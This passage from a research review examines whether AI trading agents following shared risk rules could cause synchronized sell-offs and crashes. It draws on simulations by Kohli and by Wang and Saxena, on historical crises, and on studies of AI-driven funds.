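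Loss limits depend on how far a portfolio has fallen from its highest value. Kohli's version halves a client's exposure after a loss of 15%. If cash keeps its value, a portfolio with 90% in shares reaches that limit when share prices have fallen by about 17%, one with 60% when they have fallen by 25%, and one with 30% only when they have halved. The same rule can trigger sales at different times for clients with different mixes of investments. Clients with the same mix will usually sell together, even if they bought at different times, because everyone who was invested at the market's peak measures losses from that peak.

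### Slower execution in the simple theory

A fund can spread its sales over several days. Kohli compares how this affects the two kinds of rule, using a simple theory in which each sale lowers the price permanently and in proportion to its size. Suppose a group of funds must sell enough shares to lower the price by 5%. If they sell in one day, the squared return that enters the volatility estimate is 25. If they spread the sale evenly over five days, the price falls by about 1% a day, and the squared returns add up to 5. In general, spreading a sale evenly over $H$ days divides its effect on the estimated variance by $H$, so the funds' selling triggers much less further selling under volatility targets.

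The total loss is 5% in both cases. A portfolio that was close to its loss limit will still cross it, but a few days later. Slower execution therefore weakens the loop for volatility targets but only delays it for loss limits.

If prices partly recover as new buyers arrive, slower selling helps with loss limits too. If 5% of the price effect disappears each day, spreading a sale over five days reduces the deepest fall by about 10%, and spreading it over ten days reduces it by about 20%. The simple theory also includes only the volatility that the funds cause. When Kohli added volatility from ordinary news, the ranking reversed, and slower execution helped more with loss limits than with volatility targets.

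### How many agents turn agreement into a crash

Kohli's agents follow fixed formulas, whereas Wang and Saxena studied similar feedback among agents that trade as language models do. They presented each of the three models from their fake-headline test (Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini) with 108 market situations, three times each, and recorded how often it bought, sold or held. Simulated agents then made decisions with the same frequencies. Each agent started with 300 shares worth $100 apiece and made a decision every four minutes, about as long as one published design takes to reach one. The agents decided at staggered times. Other traders, who knew the shares' true value, bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price fell below it.

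That last figure gives a rule of thumb. If others sell $n$ shares a second, the price falls until the value traders buy $n$ a second, which happens $n/80$ dollars below the true value. A programme that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, should therefore lower the price by $2.50. In the simulation without agents, the price fell by 2.6%.

Wang and Saxena then gave nearly all the agents a false report that the company was under investigation, and counted any fall of at least 5% as a crash. With agents based on DeepSeek, the market crashed in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300 or more. The results for the other two models were within eight percentage points of these.

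Two hundred agents owned only 60,000 shares, half as many as the programme sold with little harm, but they sold within one four-minute round, at about 233 shares a second. By the rule of thumb, this should have lowered the price by $2.90, so their speed does not fully explain the crashes. Each agent also sold its whole holding in one order, and the simulated market became up to five times more sensitive to each sale as volatility rose. When Wang and Saxena either split each sale into four orders or removed the extra sensitivity, 200 agents caused no crashes. However, 400 agents still crashed the market every time. They sold about 467 shares a second, enough to lower the price by $5.80 even without single-order sales or the extra sensitivity.

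Differences in timing did more to prevent crashes than differences between models. When each agent had its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 agents did so in 97%. Mixing the three models made almost no difference, because all three usually sold in response to the report.

The agents could also deepen a fall they did not start. A burst of selling that lowered the price by 9.2% without agents lowered it by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents, which tended to sell after large falls if they had already lost money. The loop formula gives the same result with a gain of about 0.47. When the agents decided every minute instead of every four, the fall reached 35.9%, equivalent to a gain of 0.74. Luna agents did not sell on price falls alone and added nothing to the crash. Mixing models did limit the fall here, to 12.8%.

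The simulated frequencies are based on only nine answers per model for each type of situation, so some of the results are uncertain. As a check, Wang and Saxena had Luna make the decisions live, at prices its own agents had already moved. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and in all five runs with 400, matching the main simulation.

The thresholds apply to a thinly traded share. In markets two, five and ten times as deep, the number of agents needed for a crash grew roughly in proportion to depth. Wang and Saxena note that 1,500 agents, enough to crash the market five times as deep, would be about 1% of the agent accounts that Robinhood reported in September. But those 1,500 accounts would all have to hold the same share and use models that reacted the same way to the same report.

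### Which controls prevented the crashes

Wang and Saxena tested two controls that work without using the language model. The first freezes agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price falls unusually far within one minute. The second prevents an agent from holding more than 300 shares and stops it from trading once it has lost 3%. They also tested the pause that American exchanges already use for large companies' shares, which stops trading for five minutes if the price stays for 15 seconds at a limit 5% above or below its recent average. The table shows the average size of the deepest price fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

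| Controls | False report | Moderate selling by others | Heavy selling by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Freeze on new orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause did not start in any of the 300 runs with a false report and 200 or 400 agents. The agents sold over about four minutes, and the price band that triggers the pause follows a five-minute average, so the band moved down with the price. Limits on individual order size would not have helped either, because each agent sold only about $30,000 worth of shares.

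The hard limits helped because they halted agents that had lost money without selling their shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced the halt with a stop-loss that sold the holding at the same 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales pushed other agents past their own limits, which triggered more sales. Freezing new orders could not prevent this because the stop-loss orders bypassed the freeze.

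The size of that collapse depends heavily on how the simulation sets prices. Each share sold lowers the price by at least $0.0004, so if all 400 agents sell their 300 shares in the same second, the price drops by at least $48 before the value traders can respond. A real market would probably attract new buyers well before then. The direction of the result is more convincing than its size, because any rule that sells after a loss adds to the fall that triggered it, whereas a halt does not.

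The freeze also stopped trading when there was no shock, because the agents' ordinary trades sometimes moved the price enough to trigger it. In an hour without a shock, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. A higher threshold reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

A more serious concern is that the freeze is itself a common gate, stopping all the agents at the same moment, including those that would have bought. That did no harm in the simulation, because the value traders always knew what the share was worth and never stopped buying. In a market where AI agents supply most of the bids, the same freeze could remove those bids just as other investors were trying to sell.

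## Diverse models or dispersed execution: a simulation that compares them

A regulator worried about AI agents selling together could press firms to use a wider range of models, or to vary their risk rules and trade more slowly. Gong's formula includes both kinds of cause but no weights for them. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, emphasise the danger of a shared foundation model, a general-purpose model on which companies build their own products. They argue mathematically that adding agents built on the same model cannot push the average loss in the worst cases below a certain floor.

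In October 2026, Kohli compared the two remedies in one simulated market. Varying the risk rules cut sudden market-wide selling by about half, while dividing clients among ten model providers made no measurable difference. This result follows partly from assumptions that leave models little influence over the whole market.

### Clients, views and risk rules

The market contains the shares of 20 large American companies. Each of about 3,000 clients has an agent that normally keeps between 30% and 90% of the client's money in those shares, spread equally, and the rest in cash. Every day the agent estimates the return on each share:

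$$\mu_{i,t} = s\,(a\,\beta_t + b\,\eta_{m(i),t} + c\,u_{i,t}) + g\,\bar{r}_t$$

The terms in brackets are random numbers for the three parts of an agent's opinion: one common to all providers ($\beta_t$), one specific to the agent's provider ($\eta_{m(i),t}$) and one personal to the client ($u_{i,t}$). Their weights satisfy $a^2 = (1-h)\rho_x$, $b^2 = (1-h)(1-\rho_x)$ and $c^2 = h$. With Kohli's settings of $h = 0.4$ and $\rho_x = 0.48$, the three parts account for 29%, 31% and 40% of the variation in opinions. Their overall size is set by $s$. The last term extrapolates each share's recent return $\bar{r}_t$, with the same strength $g$ for every agent.

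Each agent moves money towards the shares it favours, but it updates these choices only when its client talks to it, which happens more often after a large market move. The risk rules run every day regardless. Half the agents have a volatility target and 30% have a loss limit, as described in the previous section. All agents estimate volatility from the same prices with the same formula, whichever company's model they use, and they carry out the resulting trades the same day.

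Kohli also simulated an older kind of automated adviser, often called a robo-adviser. It uses the same views, but it reviews each client and applies the risk rules only once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates.

### How agents' trades move prices

Price changes that have nothing to do with the agents come from history. Kohli takes stretches of daily returns from 1990–2022, about 20 days long on average, and joins them in random order. This preserves the way that turbulent days cluster together and that shares fall together in a crisis. The agents' trades then push each price away from this path:

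$$F_t = 0.95\,F_{t-1} + q_t, \qquad d_t = \hat{\sigma}_t\,\mathrm{sign}(F_t)\sqrt{|F_t|}$$

Here $q_t$ is the agents' net purchases of a share, measured in days of normal trading volume. $F_t$ is the imbalance that other investors have not yet absorbed, $\hat{\sigma}_t$ is the share's daily volatility, and $d_t$ is the resulting change in price. If a share has a daily volatility of 2% and agents sell a quarter of a day's volume, the price falls by $\sqrt{0.25} \times 2\% = 1\%$. Selling four times as much only doubles the fall. Other investors absorb 5% of the remaining imbalance each day, so about half is left after 14 trading days.

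Agents with a small share of the market can still trade a great deal relative to normal volume. If agents hold 5% of the market and half of them cut their holdings by a fifth, they sell 0.5% of all shares. In the simulation a normal day's volume is about 0.4% of all shares, so this sale equals one and a quarter days of trading. (The simulation limits agents' trades in any share to one day's volume.)

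Kohli measures the damage as "synchronized liquidation at risk":

$$\text{SLaR}_{99} = -Q_{0.01}\left(d^{\text{index}}_{t+5} - d^{\text{index}}_t\right) \times 10{,}000$$

$d^{\text{index}}$ is the average of $d$ over the 20 shares, and $Q_{0.01}$ is the level that only the worst 1% of five-day changes fall below. The result is in basis points (hundredths of a per cent), so a value of 141 means that in the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents' own trades lower the market by at least 1.41%. Falls caused by ordinary news do not count, so the measure is zero in a market without agents. It measures tail selling, the rare episodes when agents sell the most.

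### More agents and faster trading

Tail selling was 62 basis points when agents held 1% of the market, 141 at 5% and 216 at 15%. It grew roughly with the square root of the agents' share, as expected from the square-root price formula. When Kohli instead made price changes proportional to trades and gave every agent risk rules, raising the agents' share from 5% to 20% increased tail selling from 308 to 1,052 basis points. The main results are therefore moderate in large part because of the square-root formula.

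The agents produced 1.47 to 1.90 times as much tail selling as the monthly robo-adviser, although both held the same views. At a 5% share the ratio was 1.82 with a margin of error of 0.79, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The agents differ from the robo-adviser in checking risk every day, trading at once and hearing from clients more often after large moves. The comparison does not show how much each of these differences contributes.

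The absolute figures are also uncertain. Tail selling at a 5% share was 141 basis points in one experiment and 195 in another that appears to use the same settings. Each figure averages only three or four simulated histories, and a few bad weeks can change the worst 1% considerably. Most of Kohli's comparisons are more reliable than the absolute figures because they use the same simulated histories with and without a change.

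A supervisor who watched only overall volatility would probably miss the agents' influence, because annual volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when they held 15% of the market.

### Why adding providers made no difference

Kohli varied how similar the agents' views were, from fully independent providers to a single provider for all agents. Tail selling did not rise with provider concentration, and the margin of error is consistent with an increase of at most about 6% between the two extremes.

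This is because an agent usually pays for a share it likes by selling another. If every agent prefers the clothing retailer to a bank, the retailer's shares rise and the bank's fall, but the market as a whole hardly moves. But the risk rules make agents sell all their shares at the same time.

When agents acted more strongly on their views, tail selling was lower with a single provider, at 144 basis points, than with independent views, at 205. Kohli attributes this to the square-root formula. Suppose risk rules make agents sell 4% of a day's volume in each of two shares with a daily volatility of 2%. If neither share has an existing imbalance, both fall by 0.4%. If earlier trades have left net purchases of 25% of a day's volume in one share and net sales of 25% in the other, the same sales lower each price by only about 0.08%. Agents with the same views build up larger such imbalances, so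 sales forced by the risk rules lower prices less.

Relying on that benefit in a real market would be unwise, because it mostly disappeared when Kohli made price changes proportional to trades. Even then, concentration did not increase tail selling.

### Changing the rules instead of the models

Kohli tested each remedy in a market where agents held 5% of the shares and providers were as concentrated as those of consumer chatbots. The margins in the table are 95% intervals.

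| Change | Effect on tail selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | about 0% (± 5) |
| More personal advice ($h$ raised from 0.4 to 0.8) | +6% (± 3) |
| Strong random noise added to each agent's views | +12% (± 4) |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% (± 6) |
| Varied settings for the risk rules | −52% (± 6) |
| Participation cap | −35% (± 4) |
| Five-day trades, varied settings and cap together | −63% (± 4) |
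| The same three, plus ten providers and more personal advice | −62% (± 8) |

Varying the settings means giving clients different volatility targets and loss thresholds, and updating their volatility estimates at different speeds. Some agents then sell earlier than others, so prices have some time to recover between sales.

The participation cap limits the agents' combined trading to 10% of normal daily volume once it has reached 20%. A tighter version reduced tail selling by 59% but restricted trading on more than half of all days. The version in the table applied on about 15% of days when used alone. Combined with slower trades and varied settings, it applied on fewer than 1% of days, because agents then rarely traded enough to trigger it. Because the three remedies overlap, together they cut tail selling by less than the 76% expected if each had kept its full effect.

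The cap also needs a market-wide total of agents' trades, which platforms could supply through the private procedure described earlier. With ten million clients, the cap worked as well with the private total as with the exact one. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the added noise triggered the cap on an extra 23% of days.

In the simulation, random noise did more harm than good. Ross and colleagues mention altering agents' inputs as one possible way to make their behaviour less alike. The strongest noise made agents turn over their whole portfolios about 11 times a year and cost clients the equivalent of 2.26% a year, after allowing for risk.

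The best remedy depends on which rule the agents follow. When all agents had volatility targets, varying their settings reduced tail selling by 65%, and spreading trades over five days reduced it by 19%. When all agents had loss limits, spreading trades over five days reduced tail selling by 34%, while varying the settings had no clear effect. Loss limits already take effect at different times for different clients, so varying the thresholds adds little.

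The three remedies together had no clear cost to clients. They reduced tail selling by 59% to 70% across 14 versions of the simulation with different assumptions about prices, trading volume and agents. But all 14 versions kept the same basic design, in which risk rules do not depend on the provider.

### Crowding and false information

Kohli concludes that provider concentration matters in two other ways. The first is crowding, where many agents buy or sell the same few shares. When agents acted more strongly on their views, unusually large five-day moves in single shares grew from 327 to 445 basis points, after subtracting the market's move.

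That comparison varies how strongly agents act on their views but keeps the number of providers fixed. Dividing clients among ten equal providers reduced the large moves by only 1% in the standard version and 5% when agents acted strongly. Making advice more personal reduced them by 10% and 15% respectively. Slower trades, varied settings and the cap together reduced them by 24% in the standard version. The simulation therefore supports the claim that similar views cause crowding, but it gives little reason to expect that adding providers would reduce it much.

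Concentration made a much larger difference when false information reached agents through one provider. Kohli made one provider's agents wrongly pessimistic about returns for five days. Prices fell by up to 105 basis points when the provider served 80% of agents, 67 when it served 40%, and 19 when it was one of ten equal providers. When the same error reached every provider's agents, the fall was about 122 basis points in the concentrated market and 128 with ten equal providers, so diversity gave no protection.

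More providers also mean more companies that can make a mistake. If each provider makes one such error every ten years, a market with ten equal providers will fall by 19 basis points about once a year. The concentrated market will fall by 105 basis points about once a decade and will also have some smaller falls. Diversity makes the worst case much milder but does not necessarily reduce the total damage over time.

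### Replaying the crash of 2020

Kohli also replaced the random histories with the actual returns from seven periods of stress and added the agents to each. Without agents, the 20 shares fell by 39.7% from peak to trough in the 2020 crash. Agents with 5% of the market deepened the fall by 6.1 percentage points, and agents with 10% deepened it by 8.6. With all three changes to the rules and agents at 10% of the market, the extra fall shrank to 2.5 points, but the margin of error was 2.6.

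The agents did not deepen every crisis. In 2008 they at times lowered prices by as much as 6%, but the market's low point was 1.5 percentage points higher than without them. They sold early in the long decline and bought again as volatility subsided, before the market reached that low. The 2020 crash was too fast for this, so they sold at the same time as everyone else.

These figures do not estimate what AI agents would have done in 2020, because the historical prices already reflect sales by real investors responding to higher volatility. The simulated agents react to that volatility and add their own sales, although in reality they might have replaced some of those investors. The contrast between fast and slow crises is more convincing than any single figure, because it follows from how quickly the risk rules respond.

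### What predicts a sell-off

Kohli tested whether the correlation between agents' trades could warn supervisors of sell-offs, using 240 simulated markets that differed at random in the agents' share, the number of providers, the risk rules, the speed of trading and much else. Each simulation covered five years, and Kohli used measures from the first half to predict tail selling in the second.

The best measure was a "fragility index" that combines the size of agents' trades with the market's sensitivity to them:

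$$FI = 10{,}000 \times \frac{\hat{Y}\,\hat{\sigma}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{sd}(q)}}{1-\hat{\kappa}}$$

Here $\mathrm{sd}(q)$ is the standard deviation of agents' combined daily trades relative to normal volume, $\hat{\sigma}$ is the market's daily volatility, and $\hat{Y}$ is an estimate of how strongly trades move prices. The loop gain, $\hat{\kappa}$, made almost no difference to the forecasts. The table shows how much of the variation in later tail selling each measure predicted in 80 markets that Kohli had not used to fit the forecasts.

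| Measure from the first half | Variation predicted |
|---|---|
| Fragility index | 56% |
| Variability of agents' combined trades | 35% |
| Agents' share of the market | 23% |
| Similarity of agents' views | 12% |
| Correlation between agents' trades | 1% |
| Provider concentration | −1% |

A negative figure means the forecast was slightly worse than always guessing the average. The similarity of views had some predictive value, but markets with more similar views tended to have less tail selling, the opposite of what a supervisor would expect.

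Trade correlation predicted almost nothing partly because it ignores how much the agents trade. Perfectly correlated agents do little damage if they hold 0.5% of the market. Correlation also has a weak effect on prices in this simulation. The standard deviation of combined trades grows with the square root of the correlation, and the price change grows with the square root of that standard deviation. Doubling the correlation therefore raises tail selling by only about 19%, if nothing else changes. A supervisor could easily miss such an effect when the agents' share varies thirtyfold between markets, as it does here. The test therefore shows that correlation alone is a poor warning sign, but not that it has no effect.

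The simulation also favours the fragility index, because Kohli derived the index from the same price formula that governs all 240 markets. It might do worse in a real market, where prices don't exactly follow any such formula.

### Assumptions that favour the rules

Two design choices make it very unlikely that provider diversity could reduce tail selling. First, agents' views mostly concern one share against another. If opinions about the 20 shares are independent, as the set-up suggests, an agent's average opinion of the market varies only $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 22%, as much as its opinion of a single share. The extrapolation term can make agents optimistic or pessimistic about all shares together, but it is the same for every provider, so adding providers cannot dilute it. Second, the risk rules, which cause most of the market-wide selling, also work the same way for every provider's clients.

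Both choices are realistic to some extent. Investors often move money between shares, and a wealth manager may well apply the same volatility rule whichever model it rents. But the simulation only works out the consequences of these assumptions, so it provides no independent evidence that real agents behave this way.

Kohli's agents are also formulas, not language models. Their opinions are random numbers with a fixed correlation between providers. Real models might agree more in a crisis, when one story dominates the news, and provider diversity would then help even less. Other investors appear only through the price formula, so nobody in the simulation anticipates the agents' sales or deliberately buys after them.

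There is no good way yet to check the simulated correlations against real trading. Ren and colleagues found no study that had measured herding, or the correlation of positions, among AI agents trading in live markets.

### Markets with only one share

The markets that Ross and colleagues simulated had only one share, so an agent that became pessimistic could not move its money into another. A shared view therefore moved the whole market, and the misleading comments caused large errors even without volatility targets or loss limits. This shows that Kohli's distinction between views and market-wide selling depends on what the views are about. The simulations did not test whether more providers would help, because each market contained only one model family. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that real markets have many correlated assets and more complicated liquidity.

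Other experiments with one share show that the choice of model can greatly affect prices. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested fourteen language models in a market where a share was always worth 14 units of money. DeepSeek V3 kept the price close to that value, while Llama 3.1 70B produced severe bubbles. In Kohli's simulation, by contrast, providers' opinions differ only by chance, so replacing one provider with another cannot make the market calmer.

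Mixing models does not simply average their behaviour, though, because a model can act differently when it trades with others. *Machine Spirits* combined six models in one market. Only two of them produced bubbles when trading among copies of themselves, but the mixed market had bubbles in about half of 50 runs, with prices more than five times the share's true value. Gemini 3 Flash always forecast the true value when trading among copies of itself, but followed trends when other agents did. Adding different models would have reduced the risk of bubbles in a market of bubble-prone agents but increased it in a market of Gemini agents.

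Wang and Saxena's simulations support Kohli's emphasis on execution, because staggering decisions prevented far more crashes after a fake headline than mixing models did. But the models sometimes reacted differently to the same hoax. In response to a false tweet that hackers sent from the Associated Press's account in 2013, DeepSeek and Gemini sold in more than 95% of decisions. Luna almost always held its shares, and its responses usually included a note that the news needed confirmation. For such a hoax, dividing agents equally among the three models would have kept about a third of them from selling.

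Unlike Kohli, Wang and Saxena also found that differences between clients helped. When they gave agents five different investor personalities, 200 DeepSeek agents crashed the market after the headline in 4% of runs, compared with 92% when all had the same prompt. With 400 agents, however, the market still crashed in every run. The trend-following personalities also made Luna agents sell when prices fell, which they had not done before.

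### When more providers would help

Provider diversity would matter more if models formed opinions about shares in general and acted on them. But even if those opinions caused all the tail selling, moving from today's consumer concentration to ten equal providers would reduce the standard deviation of agents' combined demand by about 20%, given Kohli's figures for agreement between providers. Under the square-root formula, that would reduce the price moves by only about 10%. The table applies the same calculation to other assumptions.

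| How trades move prices | Providers' models partly agree ($\rho_x = 0.48$) | Providers' models have nothing in common ($\rho_x = 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of the amount traded | −10% | −38% |
| In proportion to the amount traded | −20% | −61% |

Diverse models could therefore work about as well as the changes to risk rules only if views moved the whole market and different companies' models were nearly independent, and evidence on language models suggests they are not independent enough.

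Advice to ordinary investors may come closer to the first condition than Kohli assumes. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for financial advice, then gave the requests to GPT-5.2. The model recommended keeping most risky investments in diversified share funds, and it advised holding less in shares when people mentioned economic uncertainty. In a crisis, many people might mention the economy at the same time and receive the same advice to sell. If they followed it, their sales would affect the whole market instead of moving money between companies.

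The same study gives reasons to expect little from adding providers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results to GPT-5.2. The advice also let portfolios drift with market prices instead of adjusting them actively, so people who followed it might trade less than Kohli's simulated clients. But Choukhmane and colleagues simulated yearly decisions over a lifetime and did not study what people would ask or do during a crash.

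Providers would also matter more if each company's model chose its own risk rules. One model might sell when volatility passes 15% and another only at 30%, so the settings would vary without a regulator intervening. *SysTradeBench (2026)* provides a little evidence against relying on this. It tested language models on turning descriptions of trading strategies into code, and several produced nearly identical programs after three rounds of revision. But the models worked from the same descriptions, so the task itself required some similarity. Models that had to invent their own risk rules might differ more.

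Evidence from live trading supports the view that rules matter more than models, but the agents in it did not follow the rules used in the simulation. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production (2026)* followed two groups of agents for six months and found that their behaviour depended less on the models' reasoning than on the software and settings around them. It found no detectable difference in decision quality between leading models. The agents kept their borrowing at a level fixed by a slider while volatility varied by a factor of 5.7. Unlike Kohli's simulated agents, agents like these would not all sell because volatility had risen, although a large enough fall in prices could still force many of them to sell at once.

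## What trading records show

There are many records of real trades by older trading programs, but few by language-model agents. The older records are still useful because they include crises and show that traders have sold together for different reasons.

### Computers in the currency market, 2006–2007

*Rise of the Machines*, by Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, studied two years of trading between dealers on EBS, the main electronic market for the euro–dollar, dollar–yen and euro–yen exchange rates. EBS recorded whether a person or a computer placed each order, which most trading records leave out. By the end of 2007, computers took part in nearly 60% of trading in the two dollar pairs and about 80% in euro–yen. These were conventional programs that looked for small price discrepancies, split large orders or followed trends.

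The researchers could test for similarity without following individual traders. Two computers that both want to buy euros cannot trade with each other, so computers that usually take the same side will trade mostly with people. Chaboud and colleagues compared four volumes:

$$R = \frac{V_{HC}/V_{CC}}{V_{HH}/V_{CH}}$$

Here $V_{HC}$ is the volume of trades in which a human posted a price and a computer accepted it, and the other subscripts follow the same order. If traders meet at random, $R$ is 1. Suppose computers post 30% of the prices and accept 30%. With random meetings, 9% of the volume would be between two computers. If the actual figure is 7%, with 23% in each mixed category and 47% between humans, $R$ is about 1.6.

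The average value of $R$ was significantly above 1 for all three currency pairs, and for euro–dollar it was above 1 every day. Chaboud and colleagues concluded that the computers' strategies were probably less diverse than people's. The evidence is indirect, because a fast computer can also accept a human's outdated price before the human withdraws it, which raises $V_{HC}$ even if computers disagree about where the exchange rate is going. However, changes in computers' share of traders during the day lower $R$. If computers were 10% of traders in half of the day's trading and 50% in the other half, random meetings would give an $R$ of about 0.4 for the whole day.

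Correlated trading did not make the currency market more volatile on average. Days with more computer trading were somewhat more volatile, but volatility may have attracted computer trading. To separate cause from effect, Chaboud and colleagues used the share of trading floors equipped for computer trading. Equipping a floor takes months, so one turbulent day could not affect this share. All their estimates suggested that computer trading reduced volatility, though most were not statistically significant. A typical monthly rise in computer trading would have lowered annual euro–dollar volatility from about 6.8% to 6.7%. The trading-floor data changed only once a month, so the two years of daily observations provide much less evidence than their number suggests.

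In the journal version of the study, Chaboud and colleagues (2014) again found highly correlated strategies and no harm to market quality, "at least not on average". That average can hide bad days such as 16 August 2007, when the yen rose sharply against the dollar twice, at about six in the morning and at noon in New York. Both times, computers as a group sold dollars aggressively, mostly to human traders. Human traders started more trades than computers did, but their purchases and sales nearly cancelled out. After noon, human traders bought dollars and partly reversed the move.

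The trades that day were probably correlated because many funds were using the same strategy, the carry trade. They had borrowed yen at low interest rates to invest in other currencies, and they rushed to repay the loans. This kind of rush can happen without trading programs. In October 1998, before EBS allowed them, the yen rose by about 7% in a single day.

High-frequency trading firms, which use computers to trade within fractions of a second, also tend to trade alike. Benos, Brugler and colleagues (2017), in *Interactions among High-Frequency Traders*, found that these firms' trades in British shares were more alike than those of a comparison group of investment banks. When the firms traded together, prices moved and did not move back, which suggests that the firms were reacting to real information. Their trades were therefore alike mostly because they shared a strategy of trading quickly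 on the same news.

### Three crises with three common elements

In the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%, many sellers were following the same kind of risk rule. Institutions with portfolio insurance had to sell as prices fell, whatever they thought the shares were worth. The Brady Commission, the presidential task force that investigated the crash, found that a small number of institutions did much of this selling, and that other traders sold early because they expected these institutions to sell more. Kohli's simulation leaves out such anticipation, so it may understate how much damage a predictable rule can do.

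Many quantitative funds, which choose shares by statistical models, had similar holdings in August 2007 and suffered large losses between 7 and 9 August. Khandani and Lo, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, argued that at least one large fund had sold its portfolio quickly. This lowered the prices of shares that other funds owned and raised the prices of shares they had bet against, so those funds cut their positions too. A fund could lose money even without bad news or a sell signal from its own model.

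Khandani and Lo applied a simple strategy to historical prices, buying recent losers and betting against recent winners. Without borrowed money, the strategy lost 6.9% in three days and regained 5.9% on the fourth. A forced sale would produce this pattern, but Khandani and Lo inferred the sale from prices and did not have the funds' trading records.

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 began with a single seller, so it is a poor example of many traders reaching the same decision. An investment firm used an algorithm to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm was set to account for 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko and colleagues, 2017) used records that identified every account in that futures market. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts but soon resold them, often to one another, because they kept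 their holdings small. Their trading increased the volume, which made the seller's algorithm sell faster. The price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. A five-second halt in trading ended the fall.

The high-frequency firms did share a risk rule of keeping their holdings small, even on calm days. The rule became harmful when combined with an algorithm that treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. A regulator who looked only for firms with similar models could have missed this combination.

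### Live trials of language-model traders

In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the company Nof1, six leading language models traded cryptocurrency derivatives with real money, starting with $10,000 each. The first season lasted about two and a half weeks in October and November 2025. Most of the models lost money. Ren and colleagues report that each model had to give a justification, a confidence score and an exit plan with every trade.

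Alpha Arena could have been a good test of whether different models trade alike, because all six models in the contest received the same instructions and market data. But it is among the studies in which Ren and colleagues found no measure of herding or correlated positions. The season was also too short to give a precise answer. With 17 daily observations, two unrelated agents would have a correlation above 0.48 or below −0.48 about one time in twenty.

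Agent Market Arena, the benchmark introduced in *When Agents Trade* (2025), combined four agent designs with five language models. According to Ren and colleagues, an agent's design affected its profit more than its language model did. Comparing the trades made by each combination, rather than only the profits, could show whether agents trade more alike when they share a model or when they share a design.

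Other live trials provide only hints. In DeepFund, nine models traded for 24 days while the S&P 500 fell by 6.9%, and eight of them lost money. An investor who held the index would have lost money too, so these losses are weak evidence that the models traded together. LiveTradeBench found that models had distinct and stable trading styles, which suggests some diversity, although agents with different styles can still sell at the same time.

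The Hygentra records come closer to a measurement of how much agents' trades overlap, but most of those trades were simulated. Agents that trade on a blockchain leave a public record of every transaction, so anyone can calculate how often two accounts trade together. However, the blockchain does not record which model, if any, made each trading decision.

### Funds that use AI

Investment funds have used older forms of AI for years, and their records are far more extensive. In *Implications of AI Usage for Financial Stability*, Leung, Wong and Lu (2025) searched the prospectuses of 87,090 share funds for signs that AI helped choose investments. ChatGPT classified the prospectuses that contained relevant keywords, Claude checked the results, and the researchers settled disagreements by hand. They then compared 2,698 AI-driven funds with 2,374 others of similar age, size and investment focus,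 using monthly holdings from January 2022 to June 2024.

The study tested whether each fund's holding of an asset changed in the same direction as the combined holdings of the other funds in its group. The coefficient was 0.18 for AI-driven funds and 0.14 for the rest. The gap was larger for derivatives, where the coefficients were 0.20 and 0.12. These coefficients measure how strongly a fund's holding changes with its group's. They are not mean pairwise correlations, so they can't be used in the formula for the effective number of agents.

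Leung and colleagues measured changes in the logarithm of one plus the number of shares a fund held, which also affects what the coefficients mean. Going from no shares to 10,000 counts as a change of 9.2, while going from 10,000 to 20,000 counts as only 0.7. At least half of the changes were zero, yet the standard deviation across all changes was 4.27. The results therefore depend heavily on funds that entered or left an asset completely in the same month.

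How a fund used AI mattered more than whether it used AI. The table distinguishes funds that used AI to predict asset values from those that used it to analyse market sentiment, often to follow trends. The last column shows how funds changed their holdings of risky assets in the 25% of months with the highest expected volatility.

| Use of AI | Link with funds that use AI in the same way | Link with other AI funds | Risky holdings in stressed months |
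|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting asset values | 0.20 | −0.03 | +2% |
| Analysing market sentiment | 0.13 | −0.11 | −11% |
| Other uses | 0.02 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) | −1% (not significant) |

Funds without AI reduced their risky holdings by 2% in the same months. When Leung and colleagues used two other definitions of market stress, the sentiment funds still sold 11% and the funds that predicted values still bought. The AI-driven funds did not all rush to sell, because 88% of them used AI to predict values and only 15% used it to analyse sentiment (some did both). The result could be quite different if more funds followed sentiment.

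This is the best large-scale evidence that funds with similar uses of AI trade alike, but it does not establish that AI is the reason. The researchers did not match funds on whether they followed quantitative rules, so an AI-driven fund may differ from its match because it uses a formula, with or without AI, while people pick the other fund's shares. News about one company, such as a retailer's profit warning, could also lead funds to trade alike, and the analysis removes only movements common to all assets in a month. Monthly data also cannot distinguish funds that sell in the same minute from funds that sell three weeks apart. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that prospectuses may describe a fund's use of AI inaccurately.

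AI hedge funds may be a counterexample, but the evidence reversed between drafts of the same paper. In *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026) found that AI hedge funds' returns moved together less than those of other hedge funds. The average correlation between two funds' returns was 0.021 for AI funds and 0.124 for the others, according to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026). The August 2025 version reported that AI funds' returns moved together more than the others'. The result probably depends on how the researchers classify the funds or adjust their returns, so neither version should carry much weight alone.

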